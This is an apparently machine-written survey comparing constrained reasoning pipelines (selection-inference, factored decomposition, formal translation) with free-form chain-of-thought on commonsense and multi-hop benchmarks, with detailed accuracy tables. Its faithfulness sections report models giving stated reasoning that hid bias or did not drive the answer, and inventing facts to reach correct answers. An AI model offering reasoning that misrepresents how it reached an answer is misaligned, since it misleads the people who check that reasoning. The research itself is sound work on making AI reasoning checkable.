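# Where constrained reasoning pipelines lose accuracy on commonsense and open-ended tasks

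## Free-form reasoning, three constrained designs and the tasks used to compare them

Chain-of-thought is text in which a large language model works through a question before it states an answer. In the usual, free-form version, the model writes this reasoning in one pass and in any format. A constrained pipeline splits the reasoning into fixed steps and limits what each step receives, so that the answer has to come from the text produced in earlier steps. Such pipelines can do very well on logic puzzles and arithmetic, but they often do worse than free-form reasoning from the same model on commonsense questions, questions that need facts from several texts, and matters of judgment.

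### Free-form chain-of-thought

*Rethinking with Retrieval* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) uses the question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" as its running example. A model that reasons step by step writes that Aristotle died in 322 BC, that the first laptop dates from 1980, and that the answer is therefore no. The whole question and every sentence written so far stay in the model's context. The model can use any fact it learned in training, skip a step or change its approach halfway.

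Nothing forces the answer to agree with the reasoning, though. He et al. give an example in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was asked whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan. Its reasoning gave the mountain's height as 3,776 metres and the sea's depth as about 3,741 metres, but its answer was that the top would not stick out.

### Three constrained designs

Selection-inference comes from Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, and needs a text to go with the question. A selection module receives the text and the question and picks out a few of the text's statements, without adding any of its own. An inference module then receives only those statements, without the question, the rest of the text or any record of earlier steps. It writes one new statement, which joins the text for the next round, and the last such statement serves as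 the answer. In the Aristotle case, the text would have to supply both dates, and the inference module would work out that one came long before the other without seeing the question. Creswell and Shanahan (2022) explain in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* that the question is withheld because a module that could read it might "cheat" and go straight to an answer.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), at the AI company Anthropic, tested factored decomposition in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. The model reads the full question and writes a list of subquestions. It then answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without the original question or the other subquestions. An earlier answer is included only if the model copies it into the subquestion's wording. For example, the model would answer when Aristotle lived in one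 context and when the laptop was invented in another, each from memory. In a final step, it receives the original question again, with all the subquestions and their answers. The paper also tested chain-of-thought decomposition, in which the model writes the subquestions and answers in a single pass, with the original question and its earlier work in the same context. This version is a useful control because both designs use subquestions. If only factored decomposition loses accuracy, the separation of contexts is the likely cause.

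In formal translation, the model rewrites the whole question as a program or a set of logical formulas. A solver, which is a program that computes an answer by fixed rules, then runs the result. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) uses Python, a language for planning problems, and the logic language Datalog, in which a question about whether a pear sinks becomes a comparison of densities. *Logic-LM* (2023) works the same way but also translates the solver's output back into ordinary language. The solver receives only the formal code, so it cannot use the question's original wording or any knowledge of the world that the translation left out. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys a family of these systems, which differ mainly in the formal language and the solver.

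The three designs exclude different information. Selection-inference tries to keep the model's background knowledge out of the argument. Factored decomposition lets the model use that knowledge on every subquestion but hides the surrounding question. Formal translation lets the model use both its background knowledge and the full question while it writes the program, but neither is available once the solver starts.

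### Why accept the constraint

Constrained designs are appealing because the answer must pass through steps a person can check. Creswell and Shanahan want users to be able to inspect the assumptions and intermediate conclusions, find any mistake, and decide whether to believe the result. Free-form reasoning often doesn't allow this, even though it also shows steps. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models justified answers that were biased against demographic groups without mentioning the bias, and in which the final answer often stayed the same after experimenters cut the reasoning short or put errors into it. Checking the reasoning is of little use when it has no effect on the answer. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" when it reflects how the model got to its answer.

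The constraints guarantee less than they may seem to. A selection-inference trace is logically valid only if each small inference is correct, and nothing in the design guarantees that. *Logic-LM* promises faithful reasoning only where the model has formulated the problem correctly. Lyu and colleagues explicitly make no claim that the translation stage is interpretable, and they acknowledge that a faithful chain can still lead to a wrong answer. In factored decomposition, the model is given the original question again at the final step and could in principle ignore the subanswers.

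### The tasks

StrategyQA matters most here because its questions look simple but leave their reasoning steps unstated. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected 2,780 such yes/no questions in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, 2,290 for training and 490 for testing. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" is explicit because its wording contains the steps. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" needs the same steps, but the reader has to think of comparing dates. Geva and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a question is explicit if someone can write out its steps using only the question's own content words, and implicit if the steps need new ones. Two experts reviewed 100 of the questions and judged 82% of them implicit.

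StrategyQA questions take about 2.9 steps to answer on average. Some steps look up a fact and others perform an operation, such as a comparison, on facts already found. About 47% of the answers are "yes". Random guessing would score about 50%, and always answering "no" would score 53.9% on the test set. The dataset includes Wikipedia paragraphs as evidence, but the questions don't supply the facts needed to answer them, so a model given only the question must recall those facts.

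Geva and colleagues also tried to exclude questions with no definite answer, such as whether a hamburger counts as a sandwich or whether chocolate tastes better than vanilla. They did allow answers that are very likely but not certain, such as that wood does not conduct electricity, although damp wood might. StrategyQA is therefore a rather weak test of judgment, though it is a fair test of finding unstated steps.

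HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Some are bridge questions, where the reader must find one fact to look up another. For example, to name the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" came out, the reader must first identify the singer. Others are comparisons, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. In the "distractor" setting, the model gets the two paragraphs it needs, shuffled with eight others. In the "full wiki" setting, it must find them among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

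Radhakrishnan and colleagues kept only this task's yes/no questions, which make up about 6% of a sample that Yang and colleagues analysed. Yang and colleagues had added yes/no questions as part of the comparison type, so the reduced version must have lost most or all of the bridge questions. The prompt format also includes only the question and answer choices, without the Wikipedia paragraphs, so this version tests recall and comparison far more than reading.

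OpenBookQA supplies part of the knowledge needed to answer each question. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset, which has 5,957 four-choice elementary science questions written around a "book" of 1,326 facts. For example, the book might include the fact that metal conducts heat, but to choose a steel spoon over a cotton hat as the better heat conductor, the model must also know from common knowledge that steel is a metal.

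*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, with no accompanying text. Some people get these questions wrong because of a popular misconception, for example about what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles a lot. Answering correctly depends more on avoiding a familiar falsehood than on chaining reasoning steps.

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) presents EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 grade-school science questions. Each question has a tree that shows how the answer follows from simple facts, in 3.2 steps on average. Task 1 supplies every sentence the tree needs, Task 2 adds 15 to 20 irrelevant ones, and Task 3 gives only a large corpus to search. In the original tasks, the system was given the answer and had to build the tree. Creswell and Shanahan turned this into a question-answering test by restoring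 the multiple-choice options and hiding the answer. Annotators counted a step as valid if a person would typically make that inference, which is a looser standard than strict deduction.

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) is the most artificial of the six. It uses small theories generated from English templates, such as "Charlie is blue, blue people are kind, kind people are young." Answers depend only on the supplied text, so knowledge about real people doesn't help. Questions need up to five reasoning steps. In the closed-world version, anything that cannot be proved from the text counts as false, while the open-world version adds "unknown" as a third answer.

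| Task | Are the needed facts supplied? | Score from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | No, when the model gets the question alone | 50% |
| HotpotQA, distractor setting | Yes, among irrelevant paragraphs | Close to zero, as most answers are names, dates or phrases |
| HotpotQA, yes/no questions without paragraphs | No | 50% |
| OpenBookQA | In part, when the model gets the book | 25% |
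| TruthfulQA | No | Varies with the number of true and false options |
| EntailmentBank, Tasks 1 and 2 | Yes | 25% on a question with four options |
| ProofWriter | Yes | 50% closed-world, 33% open-world |

Researchers have tested the designs on different mixes of these tasks. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins assume that the text contains everything needed to solve the problem, and they chose 10 tasks from a pool of 50 partly to fit that assumption. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested factored decomposition on StrategyQA, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA and the reduced HotpotQA, where the model has to supply most of the facts from memory. A difference in scores between the two designs may therefore reflect the tasks as much as the designs.

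### The accuracy gap

The accuracy gap is the accuracy of free-form chain-of-thought minus the accuracy of the constrained pipeline, in percentage points, on the same model and questions:

gap = accuracy(free-form) − accuracy(constrained)

A positive gap means the constraint lowers accuracy. The same gap is more serious on a task with a higher guessing rate. Suppose free-form reasoning scores 90% and a pipeline scores 80%. On a yes/no task, the pipeline has lost 10 of the 40 points that separate free-form reasoning from guessing, or 25%. On a four-choice task, it has lost 10 of 65 points, or about 15%.

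The comparison is informative only if both methods use the same model, questions and sampling budget (how many attempts each method gets). Published studies often break one of these conditions, sometimes for good reasons. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins compare a 7-billion-parameter model inside their pipeline with a 280-billion-parameter model outside it. This is a striking way to show that structure can make up for size, but it cannot measure how much accuracy is lost to the constraint. He et al. evaluate on 229 questions from StrategyQA's training set because the test set's answers are not public, so their scores are not exactly comparable with scores from other subsets.

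Differences in sampling are easier to overlook. Lyu and colleagues report some results from a single output and others from a majority vote over 40. Voting can correct scattered errors, so comparing a pipeline that gets 40 attempts with free-form reasoning that gets one would confound the effect of the pipeline with the effect of voting. Radhakrishnan and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They use one model throughout, include the same 14 worked questions in every prompt that has examples, and always draw five samples and keep the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. Even then, the methods differ in how many model calls they make, since factored decomposition calls the model again for every subquestion.

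They also use only 300 questions per task. At an accuracy of around 85%, chance can move a score on 300 questions by about 4 points in either direction. Running both methods on the same questions reduces the uncertainty about the gap, because hard questions tend to lower both scores, but a gap of 2 or 3 points on one task of this size is still weak evidence of a real difference.

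## Selection-inference: reasoning only from facts picked out of a given text

Selection-inference takes every premise from the supplied text, so it works well when that text is complete, as in most logic puzzles. It has trouble when an answer depends on common knowledge that is missing from the text.

### The algorithm

Creswell and colleagues use one language model for both modules, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Gopher family, and change only the prompt. Each prompt contains five worked examples. The process starts from a question q and a context C₀, which is a list of facts and rules. Round t then has three parts:

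selection: sₜ = Select(q, Cₜ)

inference: fₜ = Infer(sₜ)

update: Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {fₜ}

The question appears only in the first line. *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (2024) treats selection-inference as chain-of-thought with each step split in two, but in ordinary chain-of-thought both halves of a step can use the question.

At first the researchers had the selection module generate its choice as ordinary text, but it often made up facts, so they switched to scoring. For each statement in the context, the program adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the statement's words, given the question and anything already selected. It selects the statement with the highest total, then repeats this to add another. Suppose the context includes "Gertrude is a wolf" and "wolves are afraid of mice", and the question is what Gertrude is afraid of.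 Once the program has selected those two statements, the inference module uses them to write that Gertrude is afraid of mice, and that sentence becomes part of the context.

This first version had no way to detect when it had finished, so it ran for a fixed number of rounds. On ProofWriter, the researchers generally set the number of rounds to the number of steps in the known proof, which is unavailable for a new question.

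### The halter and the beam search

Creswell and Shanahan addressed the stopping problem later in 2022. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for each module on single steps from existing proofs, instead of using prompts. In this version, the selection module outputs sentence labels such as "sent 3", and the program pastes in the matching sentences.

A reasoning step here consists of a selection and an inference, and a trace is a series of steps. A trace is *connected* if every selected statement comes from the context or from an earlier inference. It is *valid* if it is connected and each inference follows logically from its selection. The labels guarantee that a trace is connected, but not that it is valid.

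The new module, the halter, checks the latest inference after each round. On multiple-choice questions, it first uses the question and the inference to determine whether it can answer. If it can, it then receives the inference and the answer options, without the question, and picks the option that matches best. If the system reaches its limit on rounds without an answer, it returns "Unknown".

Beam search lets the system consider several traces at once. It generates P candidate steps and keeps the best B. It then extends each of those with P new candidates, keeps the best B of the resulting B × P traces, and repeats this until every remaining trace has halted. Another model, the value function, ranks the traces by estimating how likely the latest step is to be correct. Its training data included proofs that the researchers had corrupted by replacing one supporting statement with a random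 one.

One of their examples asks what would most reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The options are feedback for pilots, flight information for passengers, more aircraft and more runways. The context has three sentences: a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, airports have runways, and more pathways in an area usually mean less congestion there. In the first round, the selection module picks the two sentences about runways, and the inference module concludes that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. This doesn't answer the question, so a second round follows. The selection module picks that conclusion and the sentence about congestion, and the inference module concludes that more runways at an airport usually mean less congestion. The halter matches this to the option about runways.

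Without the third sentence, the selection module has no fact that connects runways to congestion, yet few people would bother to write that sentence down.

### Results on logic tasks

Creswell and colleagues tested the first version on ten tasks, five from ProofWriter and five from bAbI, a set of short artificial stories and puzzles. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.75% with selection-inference and 41.32% with chain-of-thought. A model 40 times larger reached only 44.03% with chain-of-thought. On the bAbI deduction task, which includes the question about Gertrude, selection-inference was 100% accurate.

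The same paper gives a separate reason to think that picking out facts helps. On a set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia, plain language models averaged 13.62% with no text, 1.47% with whole paragraphs, both relevant and irrelevant, and 35.55% with only the relevant facts.

However, the 17-point lead over chain-of-thought is less reliable than it looks. On ProofWriter's true/false questions, where guessing gives 50%, selection-inference averaged 57.93% and chain-of-thought 15.73%. A score that far below chance can't reflect reasoning alone. The free-form baselines had to reproduce the expected answer exactly, whereas the selection-inference program always gave a usable answer because it marked a statement false whenever none of its inferences matched it. If the ten tasks carry equal weight, the lead comes entirely from ProofWriter, and chain-of-thought was about 7 points ahead on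 the bAbI tasks.

One bAbI example shows how the constraint can leave out relevant evidence when a conclusion is only probable. The task is to infer the colour of Julius, a rhino, from a context that mentions three other rhinos, two white and one green. The selection module picked the green one, and the inference module concluded that Julius is green. Creswell and colleagues present this as a strength, because a reader can see which fact led to the answer. But the inference module did not receive the facts about the two white rhinos, so it could not weigh them against the green one.

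A later test with a much larger model was less favourable to selection-inference. *LAMBADA* (2022) introduced a method that works backwards from the statement to be proved to the facts, and compared it with selection-inference and chain-of-thought, all using PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. On five-step ProofWriter problems with "unknown" as a possible answer, the new method scored 44% higher than chain-of-thought and 56% higher than selection-inference. On five-step problems from PrOntoQA, another artificial logic dataset, it scored 37% and 113% higher, respectively. Selection-inference must therefore have scored about 8% below chain-of-thought on ProofWriter and 36% below it on PrOntoQA, in relative terms.

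The main difficulty was selection. Each new inference makes the context longer, so the selection module has more combinations to choose from, and its success rate fell in later rounds. Among problems wrongly answered "unknown", 71% of the traces contained repeated inferences, and in 7% all five inferences were the same.

Chain-of-thought's higher scores don't mean that it reasoned better. *LAMBADA* examined 50 five-step ProofWriter problems that chain-of-thought had answered correctly and found a correct proof in only 28%. The model often invented a fact or rule that led directly to the right answer.

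### The cost on science questions

EntailmentBank gives a better-controlled comparison. Creswell and Shanahan trained a second model of the same size to write the whole proof in one pass, given the question and free to cite anything. They then gave the last line of that proof to the same halter, so the two systems differ mainly in how they produce the proof. The gap in the table uses the freely written proof as the free-form method.

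| Task | Selection-inference | Freely written proof | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank Task 1 | 72.4% | 78.5% | 6.1 |
| EntailmentBank Task 1, with search | 83.2% | 82.9% | −0.3 |
| EntailmentBank Task 2 | 55.9% | 60.3% | 4.4 |
| EntailmentBank Task 2, with search | 72.9% | 76.2% | 3.3 |
| ProofWriter, all depths | 78.3% | 79.9% | 1.6 |
| ProofWriter, all depths, with search | 88.1% | 85.4% | −2.7 |

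Without search, the constraint lowers accuracy by 6.1 points on Task 1, where the text contains only the needed facts, and by 4.4 points on Task 2, where it also contains irrelevant ones. Search removes the gap on Task 1 but not on Task 2. These differences are small. On the 340-question test set, the largest gap is 21 questions, and the Task 2 gap with search is 11. On ProofWriter, search puts selection-inference ahead, by 6.6 points on five-step problems.

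The difference is likely because the inference module does not see the question. In ProofWriter, a rule and the facts that satisfy it lead to one obvious conclusion, and the module wrote the expected sentence almost every time it received a correct selection. Two facts about science can support many conclusions, and which one is useful depends on the question. On EntailmentBank, the module's sentence was close enough to the expected one in 64% of cases, by an automatic similarity measure. Some of the other 36% may have been sound conclusions that did not help answer the question.

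With search, the freely written proofs included made-up facts in 18% of problems on Task 1 and 40% on Task 2, compared with 1% and 0% for selection-inference. A user who wants to check the argument might reasonably accept 3 points lower accuracy to avoid made-up facts.

Creswell and Shanahan also trained a model to write a proof and then the answer in one pass, which is closer to ordinary chain-of-thought. It scored 64.6% on Task 1 and 7.8% on Task 2, well below selection-inference on both. But 7.8% is far worse than guessing among four options, so the model probably failed for reasons mostly unrelated to the quality of its reasoning.

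### From a finished proof to an answer

The halter can answer incorrectly even when it is given a perfect proof. With the reference proofs, it scored 100% overall on ProofWriter but only 88.8% on EntailmentBank.

A ProofWriter proof ends with the statement in question or its negation, so the halter only has to compare two nearly identical sentences. On EntailmentBank, the halter has to decide which of four differently worded options is supported by the proof's freely worded last sentence. It isn't given the question, which might have helped it choose between options with similar support.

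For example, one question asks how to categorize wave energy and tidal energy. The system correctly inferred that both are renewable, but when the halter turned this inference into an answer, it wrongly chose an option beginning "Wave energy is renewable" over "Both are renewable".

The mismatch can also lead to a correct answer. Another question was what kind of air mass forms over the ocean near the equator. The last inference established only that the air would be warm, which fits both "moist and warm" and "dry and warm". The halter correctly picked "moist and warm".

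The freely written proofs in the table went through the same halter, so this loss affects both columns and doesn't show up in the gap between them. Ordinary chain-of-thought avoids the problem because the model still has the question in context when it answers.

### Blocking what the model already knows

Creswell and Shanahan also tested whether their system relied on the text. They replaced each EntailmentBank context with one from a different problem, so the supplied facts were useless. Selection-inference with the halter still answered 9.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 30.0% for the model that writes a proof and then an answer.

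They treat the low score as a strength, and for their purposes it is, because a system that answers correctly from an irrelevant text can't have got the answer from its stated reasoning. But the 30.0% is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it may seem, since guessing would give about 25%. Selection-inference can score below 25% because it can return "Unknown".

A similar test on ProofWriter is more convincing. The researchers kept the rules but removed the facts, making a proper proof impossible. The proof-and-answer model still scored 61.2%, only 4.3 points less than with the full text, so it had barely been using the facts. Selection-inference fell by 48.8 points to 29.5%, and in 69.7% of cases it correctly reported that it couldn't answer.

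Whether blocking stored knowledge helps depends on the question. *ACCORD* (2024), a benchmark built from commonsense questions, adds statements that lead to the usual answer, but a model can ignore them and answer from memory. In an "anti-factual" version, the statements lead to a different answer, which a model will give only if it reasons from them. Selection-inference should suit the anti-factual version. On ordinary commonsense questions, what the model remembers is often correct, but selection-inference prevents the model from using it.

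Selection-inference doesn't completely block outside knowledge either, because the inference module is a language model and may add a fact from its training data to the sentence it writes.

### Commonsense questions with no text supplied

Creswell and colleagues used StrategyQA only to measure how well plain language models reason, and those models scored close to chance on it. It was one of their 50 original tasks, but they did not include it in the ten they used to test selection-inference, all of which came with the necessary facts.

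Selection-inference seems to have no published score on StrategyQA, so nobody knows how large the accuracy gap with free-form reasoning is there. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports 75.6% for free-form reasoning with PaLM 540B. Selection-inference couldn't attempt these questions unless something else first supplied a text.

One solution is to let the system search for facts as it reasons. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this with FAME, a system described in *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* that can search a collection of science facts. FAME turns each answer option into a statement and tries to prove it, choosing each step by looking ahead to where it might lead. With the facts supplied, it scored 91.5% on EntailmentBank Task 1 and 78.2% on Task 2, beating selection-inference on both with much smaller language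 models. When it had to find the facts itself, it scored 67.1%. This drop of 24 points from Task 1 is four times the largest gap in the table above, which suggests that not having the text lowers accuracy far more than restricting how the system uses it.

Hong and colleagues also tested larger models on EntailmentBank questions. GPT-3 with chain-of-thought scored 86%, and an early version of ChatGPT scored 92%. These results appear to come from a sample of only 50 questions, and the models were over 200 times larger than FAME's, so the gap between their scores and FAME's doesn't measure how much the constraint lowers accuracy. When the researchers checked the reasoning behind the chosen answers, they judged every fact and step sound in 46% of FAME's cases, 14% of ChatGPT's and 4% of GPT-3's.

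The alternative is to let the model supply premises from memory, but make it write them down and check them. *Entailer* (2022) works backwards from a possible answer. The model proposes premises that would imply the answer, then rates its confidence in each premise and in whether the answer follows from them. The system multiplies these ratings and keeps the highest-scoring proof. This lets the model use knowledge that selection-inference excludes, but it can also introduce its own mistakes. In the evaluation by Hong and colleagues, *Entailer* scored 72.8% for the truth of its facts, while FAME, which took its facts from a fixed collection, scored 100%.

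*LogicTree* (2025) also does logical reasoning from supplied premises, and it addresses the problem of selecting premises that *LAMBADA* had exposed. It breaks the selection into smaller parts and stores derived facts for later steps.

*SMART* (Vallurupalli and Ferraro, 2026) describes a system that writes its own premises to judge scientific claims. With ordinary chain-of-thought, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 wrongly accepted the claim that deleting the gene for a protein called JAM-A makes the gut less permeable. SMART identifies the main things a claim involves and has the model write pairs of opposing statements about each, for example that JAM-A promotes or inhibits the tight junctions between cells in the gut lining. It discards statements that seem false, using either the model's own knowledge or a web search, and keeps those that bear strongly on the claim. A final judge reads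 the claim together with the remaining premises, and in this case it correctly rejected the claim.

When SMART used the model's own knowledge for the check, it beat chain-of-thought by an average of about 10% on one set of claims and 5% on another. Part of that lead depends on scoring, because Vallurupalli and Ferraro gave no credit for rejecting a false claim if the explanation lacked evidence. This rule generally lowered chain-of-thought's scores more than SMART's. SMART's final judge also sees the claim, whereas selection-inference hides the question from its inference module. The result therefore supports writing premises down and checking them, but provides little evidence about hiding the question.

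## Factored decomposition: answering subquestions in separate contexts

Factored decomposition hides the original question from the model while it answers each subquestion, but the model can still use anything it learned in training. The model can therefore try to answer commonsense questions that come without a text, which it can't do under selection-inference.

### The three stages

One worked example in the prompt by Radhakrishnan and colleagues uses a question about the maiden name of the wife of the basketball player with the NBA scoring record. In the first stage, decomposition, the model reads the question and its answer options and writes a list of subquestions: which player holds the record, who the wife of [answer 1] is, and what the maiden name of [answer 2] is. The placeholders stand for answers it doesn't have yet.

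Only the first subquestion is ready to ask. In the second stage, the model receives it in a fresh context and answers that LeBron James holds the record. The model then returns to decomposition and fills in the name, so the next subquestion becomes "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" It can also drop or reword subquestions at this point. The two stages alternate until the model signals that it has enough information. In the third stage, recomposition, it receives the original question with all the subquestions and subanswers, and picks an option.

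If q is the original question, qᵢ a subquestion and aᵢ its answer, each stage turns the following input into the following output:

decomposition: q and the answers so far → the next subquestions

answering: qᵢ → aᵢ

recomposition: q and all the pairs (qᵢ, aᵢ) → the final answer

The original question is missing only from the middle line. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it stays in context throughout.

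For some questions this makes no difference. In one published sample, the question is whether The Shins formed before Paramore. Under both methods, the model generated subquestions about when each band formed, answered 1996 and 2004, and chose "yes". Each subquestion names its band, so the model can answer it without seeing the original question.

### Subquestions that do not stand alone

Other questions are harder to split. The prompt instructs the model never to write "the teacher" or "the father" in a subquestion without saying who that is, because someone else will answer it without seeing the original problem. The prompt for the answering stage includes the example question "What is the dog's name?", with "Unknown" as the correct answer.

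Kang and Li (2026) define self-contained subquestions more exactly in *DeFT-RAG*, which describes a system that answers multi-hop questions by searching a collection of documents. A subquestion is self-contained if it doesn't depend on the answer to another subquestion and it either names everything it asks about or describes it in a way that needs no further lookup. For example, "Where does the North Sea meet the Atlantic?" is self-contained, but "Where does that sea meet the Atlantic?" isn't, because only an earlier step shows which sea it means.

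Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that it couldn't answer without more context, despite being instructed not to. When one of these went unanswered, the model might ask it again without fixing the wording. Occasionally the subanswers supported several options, so the model had to choose between them at the end. The researchers describe these failures but don't count them, so it isn't clear how much each one reduces accuracy.

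A subquestion can also miss the intent of the original question even when it names everything it asks about. For the question "When should you watch out for vampires?", the correct option is that you shouldn't, because vampires aren't real. In factored decomposition, the model began its subquestions with "According to common folklore and mythology". It answered that vampires do not exist, that they are active at night, and that the phase of the moon affects them. The last subquestion was when, given these answers, you should watch out for vampires. The model answered "During a new moon", which was not one of the options, and then chose "in dark places".

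None of these subquestions made it clear that the original was about real life. The model couldn't correct this while answering them, because the separate contexts contained only the folklore version. It also couldn't aim for one of the available options, since the contexts didn't include them. Isolation was only part of the problem, because chain-of-thought decomposition also got this question wrong. With that method, the model first wrote that vampires are fictional, then generated questions about mythology and chose "at night".

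One way to preserve the meaning is to copy more of the original question into each subquestion, and the prompt includes an instruction to quote whole passages if necessary. But copying too much undoes the decomposition, because the subquestion becomes nearly the same as the original. In another sample, the question was which of two blocks with unequal mass will speed up more under the same force, and the model's second subquestion was almost identical, with a mention of Newton's second law added. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the only subquestion is the original question, which is whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States.

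*Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) relies even more heavily on rewriting. Its method solves part of a problem, rewrites the rest as a self-contained question that incorporates the result, and continues without the earlier history. If a rewrite leaves out something important, that information is unavailable to later steps.

Lost context can look like an improvement. In a separate test, users described their opinions before asking a related question, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured how often the model disagreed with the user. It disagreed 14.7% of the time with factored decomposition and 4.7% with chain-of-thought, while a model that ignored the user's opinions would disagree about 50% of the time. The researchers think the difference probably arose because the subquestions left out the information about the user, and they don't count it as evidence of better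 reasoning.

### Accuracy on the four tasks

The main experiment tested a single model on 300 questions per task. The model was fine-tuned with human feedback from the same base model as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. In the baselines, it answered directly, without any reasoning. The few-shot prompt included example questions with their answers, and the zero-shot prompt had no examples.

The researchers chose the shared set of 14 worked questions with factored decomposition in mind. They kept adding questions to fix failures they noticed, such as subquestions that didn't make sense on their own. If the choice of examples favoured any method, it was probably factored decomposition.

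| Task | Chain-of-thought | Factored decomposition | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Few-shot | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (yes/no) | 87.3% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 91.0% | 85.7% | 90.3% | 88.0% | 82.0% |
| StrategyQA | 87.0% | 83.0% | 88.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 78.7% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 61.0% |
| Average | 86.0% | 81.8% | 85.6% | 79.7% | 72.8% |

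Factored decomposition scored below chain-of-thought on all four tasks. Over the 1,200 questions, it gave about 219 wrong answers, roughly 30% more than chain-of-thought's 168 or so. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy by 6.3 points over few-shot direct answering, while factored decomposition raised it by only 2.1. However, its reasoning was more faithful, since inserting a mistake into it changed the final answer 33.6% of the time, compared with 9.6% for chain-of-thought.

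Factored decomposition scored 85.7% on OpenBookQA, compared with 88.0% for few-shot direct answering. The gap is only seven questions and could easily be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that the subquestions helped.

One possible reason is that OpenBookQA often asks for the best of four options, and the model tends to write a subquestion for each option. For example, if the question is whether a steel spoon or a cotton hat conducts heat better, a model that considers each object in a separate context may truthfully answer that both conduct some heat. The final step then has two positive answers and no comparison. This would fit the researchers' observation that subanswers sometimes support several options, although they don't say on which tasks this happened.

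### The cost of the format and the cost of isolation

Chain-of-thought decomposition can be used to split the accuracy gap between ordinary chain-of-thought and factored decomposition into two parts. Its gap from ordinary chain-of-thought is the accuracy lost by writing the reasoning as subquestions and answers, and its gap from factored decomposition is the further accuracy lost by answering the subquestions in isolation.

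| Task | Cost of format | Cost of isolation | Total gap | Standard error of total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (yes/no) | 0.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.7 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| StrategyQA | −1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The standard error estimates how far a gap would typically move if the researchers drew a different random set of questions. For two methods with accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n questions each, it is

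SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The formula for the average of four tasks is √(SE₁² + SE₂² + SE₃² + SE₄²)/4. Both formulas treat the two methods' scores as independent, but the methods answered the same questions, so the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller.

The average gap is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions the researchers sampled. The gaps on individual tasks are much less certain. Only the OpenBookQA gap reaches twice its standard error, and the TruthfulQA gap is about equal to its standard error. The results therefore support an overall loss but can't show which task has the largest loss. The ranking also depends on the measure. OpenBookQA has the largest gap in points, but factored decomposition lost about 8% of chain-of-thought's advantage over guessing there, compared with about 11% on StrategyQA and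 HotpotQA.

Isolation lowers accuracy by an average of 3.8 points, about two and a half times the standard error of 1.5. The subquestion format lowers it by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero given a standard error of 1.4. The model seems able to reason in subquestions about as well as in free prose, provided the question is still in its context.

But isolation may not account for all of the 3.8 points, because the two methods also had different prompts. In the recomposition prompt, Radhakrishnan and colleagues told the model that the subanswers are correct and that it should "defer to them on all matters". In chain-of-thought decomposition, they only asked for the most likely answer based on the text so far. The instruction to defer probably makes the reasoning more faithful, but it also makes it harder for the model to overrule a bad subanswer. They didn't measure the effect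 of this instruction by changing it while keeping the separate contexts.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this exact comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 1,433 multi-hop questions from six datasets. The models had to answer from memory. Each question came with a hand-checked plan of subquestions, so bad planning couldn't affect the results.

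The study compared three ways of answering. The model answered directly, worked through the whole plan in a single response, or received each subquestion in a separate call, with earlier answers filled in but without the original question. After the separate calls, it saw the original question again and gave a final answer. The table shows selected models and their average accuracy, with the six datasets weighted equally.

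| Model | Direct answer | Plan in one response | Separate calls | Cost of isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | 72.9% | 69.0% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.0% | 67.3% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | 62.0% | 61.7% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1% | 43.1% | 44.2% | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | 31.7% | 35.1% | −3.4 |

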